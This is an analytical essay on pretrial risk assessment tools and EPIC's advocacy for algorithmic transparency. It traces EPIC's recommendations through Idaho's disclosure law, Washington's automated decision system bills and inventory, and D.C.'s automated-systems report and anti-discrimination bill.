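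The Utah experiment had a different result. Imai and colleagues report that Utah judges were generally harsher than the PSA's recommendations, while in Dane County the recommendations were usually harsher when the two disagreed. Utah judges released 18.3 percent of people without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. Combining the paper's figures gives rearrest rates of roughly 16 and 17 percent over two years, a difference that could easily be chance. No validation study can settle whether the change is an improvement, because that depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does compared with a new crime.

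Supporters can also point to Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes a study of more than 60,000 people by the research group MDRC, which found that money bail was used less and more people were released, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. But the county also changed other policies and trained its judges, so the PSA may explain only part of these results. The same problem affects the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), which credits a package of reforms in New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, that included a risk assessment tool.

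*Liberty at Risk* said in 2020 that there was "no evidence that these tools are superior to alternative methods" of measuring risk. That was wrong about prediction when EPIC published it. The Department of Justice concludes that well-designed tools can outperform human judgment alone, and its sources include a 1994 paper on predicting violence and a 2020 paper on predicting reoffending. The advantage can disappear in a particular place, as it did in Dane County. EPIC's other claim, that the tools had "a limited positive impact on outcomes", has held up much better.

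### Regulate or abolish?

Winters never quite said whether courts should stop using the tools. He told Legal Examiner that EPIC did not condone them, but *Liberty at Risk* sets conditions for their use, including that a tool should need new authorization if it works poorly or widens disparities. His article raises the question of whether the tools are "incurable ills" but sets it aside as outside its subject. It also calls their use "incompatible with public trust" in one part and argues in the next that better rules would increase public trust.

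The Pretrial Justice Institute was more definite, announcing in February 2020, five months before EPIC's report, that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution", whatever their "science, brand, or age", because their data reflect structural racism. EPIC and Winters both quote the statement as a sign that supporters were turning against the tools. EPIC also cites Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, but that group said only that assessments alone would not achieve its goals, and continued to promote the PSA.

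The institute's reasoning is a problem for Winters's middle position. Publishing a formula resolves the complaint about secrecy, and regular local studies resolve the complaint about validation, but neither changes the arrest records. If biased records are enough to rule out a tool, they also rule out the PSA, however open or well tested it is.

Rejecting the tools doesn't necessarily lead to the presumption of release that Winters wanted. In November 2020 Californians rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, and the state kept cash bail.

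## How did this work carry into later demands for accountability?

### The four recommendations

EPIC ended *Liberty at Risk* with four recommendations for governments that continue to use risk assessment tools. The first is to publish who developed the tool, its purpose, its inputs and logic, the decision matrix, and the rules for sharing and keeping data, with no exception for trade secrets. The second is to tailor each tool to local data and the aims of local bail reform. The third is to have independent evaluators regularly test each tool for accuracy and bias and publish the results, and to require new authorization for a tool that works poorly or widens disparities. The fourth is to set minimum security and privacy standards, including limits on what data an agency collects and deadlines for deleting it.

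EPIC expected local tailoring to reduce mislabeled offenses, the problem Nebraska's prison staff had described in their e-mails. But in its recommendations, EPIC didn't specify how often "regularly" is, how badly a tool must perform before it needs new authorization, or who would grant that authorization. A Maryland bill that EPIC describes was more specific, requiring an independent study at least every three years. Without a performance threshold, a county could claim that its tool had passed even if it barely separated high-risk from low-risk people.

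Winters repeated these demands in *Layered Opacity* and added several of his own. He wanted agencies to use their buying power to require disclosure in contracts, which they could do without waiting for a new law. He also wanted judges, probation officers and police departments to publish policies on how they use the tools. This last demand fills a gap in the four recommendations, which mostly concern the tools rather than the people who use them.

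He also called for laws requiring "explainability", using four draft principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A system should give an explanation, people should be able to understand the explanation, it should reflect how the system works, and the system should indicate the limits of its knowledge. For the PSA, the first three are easy to meet. A court report could show the judge that one missed hearing added two points to the defendant's total. To meet the fourth, the report might have to include a statement that nobody had tested the tool on local defendants.

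Winters warned that a law on "automated decision systems" might not cover a tool that only makes recommendations to a judge. He wanted such laws to mention criminal justice tools explicitly.

### Idaho opens the records

EPIC and Winters most praise the law Idaho passed in March 2019, six months before EPIC began its survey. It makes public all documents and data that a developer used to build or validate a pretrial risk assessment tool, along with later records and written policies on its use. A party to a criminal case can review the calculations and data behind their own score. If a defendant asks for information about how the developer built and tested the tool, the developer can't refuse by claiming a trade secret.

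This would break down the "silos" that Winters complained about. EPIC wanted other states to go further by publishing information without waiting for a request and giving each defendant more detail.

The law is narrower than their praise suggests. The wording they quote covers pretrial tools, so the law would not clearly have helped Eric Loomis, who was challenging a sentence, and it doesn't seem to cover the LSI-R that Idaho's corrections department uses. EPIC calls the law an "exemplar" for states using algorithms in "pre-trial sentencing", which conflates two stages that the law separates.

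Neither EPIC nor Winters gives an example of a defendant using the law, so their case for it is based only on its text. The survey and the report did not lead to the law, which came before both.

### Washington's bills

Washington State considered a broader bill in 2019. HB 1655 would have created a central inventory of the automated decision systems that state agencies used, were developing or planned to buy. Agencies would have had to state each system's vendor, purpose and types of data, whether an independent party had tested it, and whether it affected anyone's legal rights. The bill died in committee, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023), a post by the technologist Jon Pincus, who took part in later efforts to regulate these systems.

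State senator Bob Hasegawa tried again with SB 5116. Winters's article dates the bill to 2020, but the Washington State Legislature (2021) records its first filing on January 8, 2021. The bill would have required an agency to publish an "algorithmic accountability report" and accept public comments for at least 30 days before developing, buying or using a system. It would also have required notice to the people affected and a way to appeal, and banned some uses of AI to profile people.

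Winters testified for SB 5116 on January 20, 2021. In a letter to the senators, he and his colleague Caitriona Fitzgerald attached *Liberty at Risk* and said the bill followed most of its recommendations (EPIC, 2021). They also asked for stronger penalties and for experts in statistics or data science to help with the reports. They praised a "redline" that would stop agencies from using any system that affects a person's constitutional or legal rights. Taken literally, that would ban every tool used to set bail, which is much more than *Liberty at Risk* had asked for.

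The letter is good evidence that Winters's work reached lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the work shaped the bill. *Liberty at Risk* had presented the 2019 bill as an example for other states, so on this point EPIC was drawing on Washington's legislation. Winters was also one of several advocates. The Nexus' *A good hearing on Automated Decision Systems, a bad privacy bill advances* describes testimony at the hearing from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and a fair-trade coalition. Two weeks later, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a Washington, D.C., policy group, wrote to support the bill's aims.

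The opponents of SB 5116 were mostly the governments that would have had to comply with it. The Association of Washington Cities (2022) objected to the staff time, the cost of new systems, the lack of money for the reports, and the wider legal liability. It also disliked a state agency making rules for cities without consulting them. The governor's office worried that the bill would endanger systems the state depended on. In February 2022 the Senate's budget committee scheduled a vote on what to do with the bill but took no action, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and the bill died.

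Hasegawa introduced a weaker version, SB 5356, in 2023. Winters testified again and pointed to similar rules in California and Colorado. Pincus counted 790 people and organizations registered in favor and 19 against, but the 19 included the governor's office, the state's technology agency and two technology industry groups. The committee let its deadline pass. By then the estimated cost of the first two years was $23 million, up from $8.5 million for the 2021 bill. The legislature carried the bill over in January 2024, the last action LegiScan lists.

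Pincus writes that the 2021 bill led lawmakers to pay for a working group of officials, researchers and advocates, which issued its report in December 2021. Its members agreed that the state should assess systems before buying them, monitor them for bias, disclose their use, and decide whether some should be prohibited. They examined one system at the state's Department of Corrections and found that the department had not adequately monitored it or tested it for bias.

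All of this resembles EPIC's recommendations, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Winters appeared with members of the group at a public event in March 2022, after the group had finished its report. Pincus, a member of the group, credits a different outside source, *Confronting Black Boxes*. Rashida Richardson wrote that 2019 report for the AI Now Institute after studying why a similar task force in New York City failed, and Pincus calls the lessons "hugely valuable".

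### What an inventory can miss

In 2022 Washington's legislature also voted to fund an inventory of the state's automated decision systems. Governor Jay Inslee vetoed the money but told agencies to carry out the inventory anyway. WaTech, the state's technology agency, published the results in *Automated Decision Systems Inventory* (2023).

Agencies identified 31 automated decision systems among 6,125 software applications in 2022, and 129 among 8,379 in 2023. Most of the increase probably came from a change in what WaTech asked them. In 2022, it asked whether an application was an automated decision system, and its guidance limited the term to systems using criteria that state or federal law had not set. In 2023, it asked whether the application used personal information and whether it made decisions that affect people, and an application went on the list if the agency answered yes to both.

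WaTech's 2022 guidance listed predicting "who is likely to recidivate" as an example of what to include, but the Department of Corrections had no entry that year. In 2023 it had an entry for its Offender Management Network Information system. Winters had been right to worry about definitions. But the wider question also brought in the teaching software Canvas and several applications for running the state's ferries, so readers have to search a longer list for the systems that matter.

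The inventory also contains much less than the accountability reports would have. The published list names each application and the agency that uses it, with short descriptions in a separate spreadsheet, while the bills would have required details of data, purpose and testing. The inventory covers only state agencies, so it leaves out the tools Winters had started with, such as the PSA, which EPIC's survey found in three Washington counties.

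EPIC had a more modest proposal, a model bill to create a state AI commission. The commission would catalogue and publish the state's uses of AI, then recommend specific rules. EPIC doesn't name an individual author, and nothing connects the draft to Winters. In his own article, Winters accepts such commissions provided they have the power to collect information and a duty to publish it.

EPIC's report describes existing task forces as "largely ineffective", mainly because they couldn't get the information they needed. New York City's task force could not agree on what an automated decision system was. Alabama and New York State created AI commissions in 2019, but EPIC does not claim that either used its model, and it names no state that did.

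### From bail to housing and benefits

EPIC next applied the methods of its state survey to a single city. *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*, released on November 1, 2022, is based on 14 months of research and more than 20 records requests. It describes 29 automated systems in about 20 local government agencies. According to EPIC (2022), the researchers also used interviews, four case studies and two vignettes about going through automated screening.

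Many of the systems work like a bail tool, in that an agency enters facts about a person and gets back a score or a ranking. These five come from the table on the web page for EPIC's *Screened & Scored in D.C.*:

| Tool | What it estimates | What the result affects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | Risk of reoffending, from 43 factors | Conditions of release |
| Structured Decision Making | Whether a young offender will reoffend | How restrictive the placement is |
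| RentGrow | Who won't pay rent on time | Admission to public housing |
| VI-SPDAT | How vulnerable a homeless person is | Who gets housing help first |
| Pondera FraudCaster | Risk of fraud in food assistance | Whom the agency suspects of fraud |

The city's pretrial tool links the two projects directly. During the earlier one, in March 2020, EPIC obtained the tool's validation study, a report on predictive bias and a list of changed factors, and it later reused all three. The new table also raises doubts about an entry in *Liberty at Risk*, which classifies the tool as static. The tool's 43 factors include drug test results and social attributes, and WTOP's *Report on 'automated decision making' in DC raises questions about accuracy, fairness* (2022) reports that employment status is among the inputs. Employment and drug use are dynamic factors by EPIC's own definition.

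EPIC again met the barriers that Winters had described. Agencies withheld information because companies claimed trade secrets, and four agencies had not answered by the time EPIC posted its documents. WTOP, a local radio station, highlighted EPIC's argument that these decisions are harder to challenge than a judge's decision, which leaves a paper trail and can be appealed. The argument applies well to someone who loses food assistance because of a fraud score, but less well to the full list of 29, which includes fingerprint matching and a website of school data that doesn't score anyone.

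Winters's role in the report is unclear. Route Fifty's *How to reduce citizen harm from automated decision systems* (2022) says the report had four authors but names only Thomas McBrien, a law fellow at EPIC. Winters spoke on EPIC's panel about the project in September, and the web page lists his separate survey of legal definitions of automated decision systems, published in October. He was clearly one of the project's public advocates, but these sources don't establish that he co-wrote the report.

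McBrien's advice to agencies was close to the 2020 recommendations. He told Route Fifty that agencies should limit data collection by contract, check where the data go, tell the public about the systems, and have an outside auditor test each one before use and again later. He also urged them to consider other solutions, since the money spent on fixing a bad system could have paid for more caseworkers. The similarity is evidence that the demands had become EPIC's standard position, whoever first wrote them. Outside EPIC, Washington Lawyer's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2024) still cited the count of systems from the D.C. findings two years later.

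### The D.C. discrimination bill

The research also served as evidence for the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, a bill that would have banned the discriminatory use of algorithms in decisions about important opportunities such as housing, jobs and credit. Companies would have had to notify people, audit their systems every year and report to the city's attorney general. Both the attorney general and the people harmed could have sued.

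Winters testified before the D.C. Council on September 22, 2022, and, according to EPIC (2022), told it about the forthcoming report. Two weeks later he and Sara Geoghegan signed EPIC's *Testimony on The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (D.C.)* (2022), which cites *Liberty at Risk* and the D.C. research. Returning to two of his earlier themes, they asked the council to require independent auditors, because the bill relied on companies' internal audits, and praised the bill's broad definition of an algorithm, arguing that even simple tools can discriminate.

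Business groups thought the bill unnecessary and expensive. Testifying for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Daniel Castro argued that civil rights laws already cover discrimination by algorithm (Castro 2021, *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities*). (ITIF dates the hearing to 2021, but it was apparently the 2022 hearing at which Winters spoke.) Castro said that if people deserve an explanation for a decision, they deserve it whether a computer or a human made it. He also warned that software suppliers would have to audit uses they know little about, and that private lawsuits would raise costs for consumers.

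Richards (2022), on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, stressed the burden on small firms, which make up 98.2 percent of the city's businesses. He asked the council to wait for NIST's framework on AI risks, the European Union's AI Act and the Chamber's own commission.

Castro's point about human decisions is good, and it would justify more disclosure everywhere. His claim that existing law is enough is weaker. A rejected tenant who doesn't know an algorithm was involved can hardly sue over it, and Winters and Geoghegan argued that discriminatory intent is nearly impossible to prove when a company keeps the essential information secret. Waiting for NIST would not have helped much either, because its framework was voluntary and the council was deciding what to require. The cost of the audits was a more serious objection, and the independent auditors EPIC wanted could have raised it.

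The council did not pass the bill in that session. Councilmember Robert White introduced a new version on February 2, 2023, and five days later the council referred it to committees. FastDemocracy's *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2023* (2023) lists nothing after a public notice on February 10, and BillTrack50 (2023) records the bill as dead on December 31, 2024.
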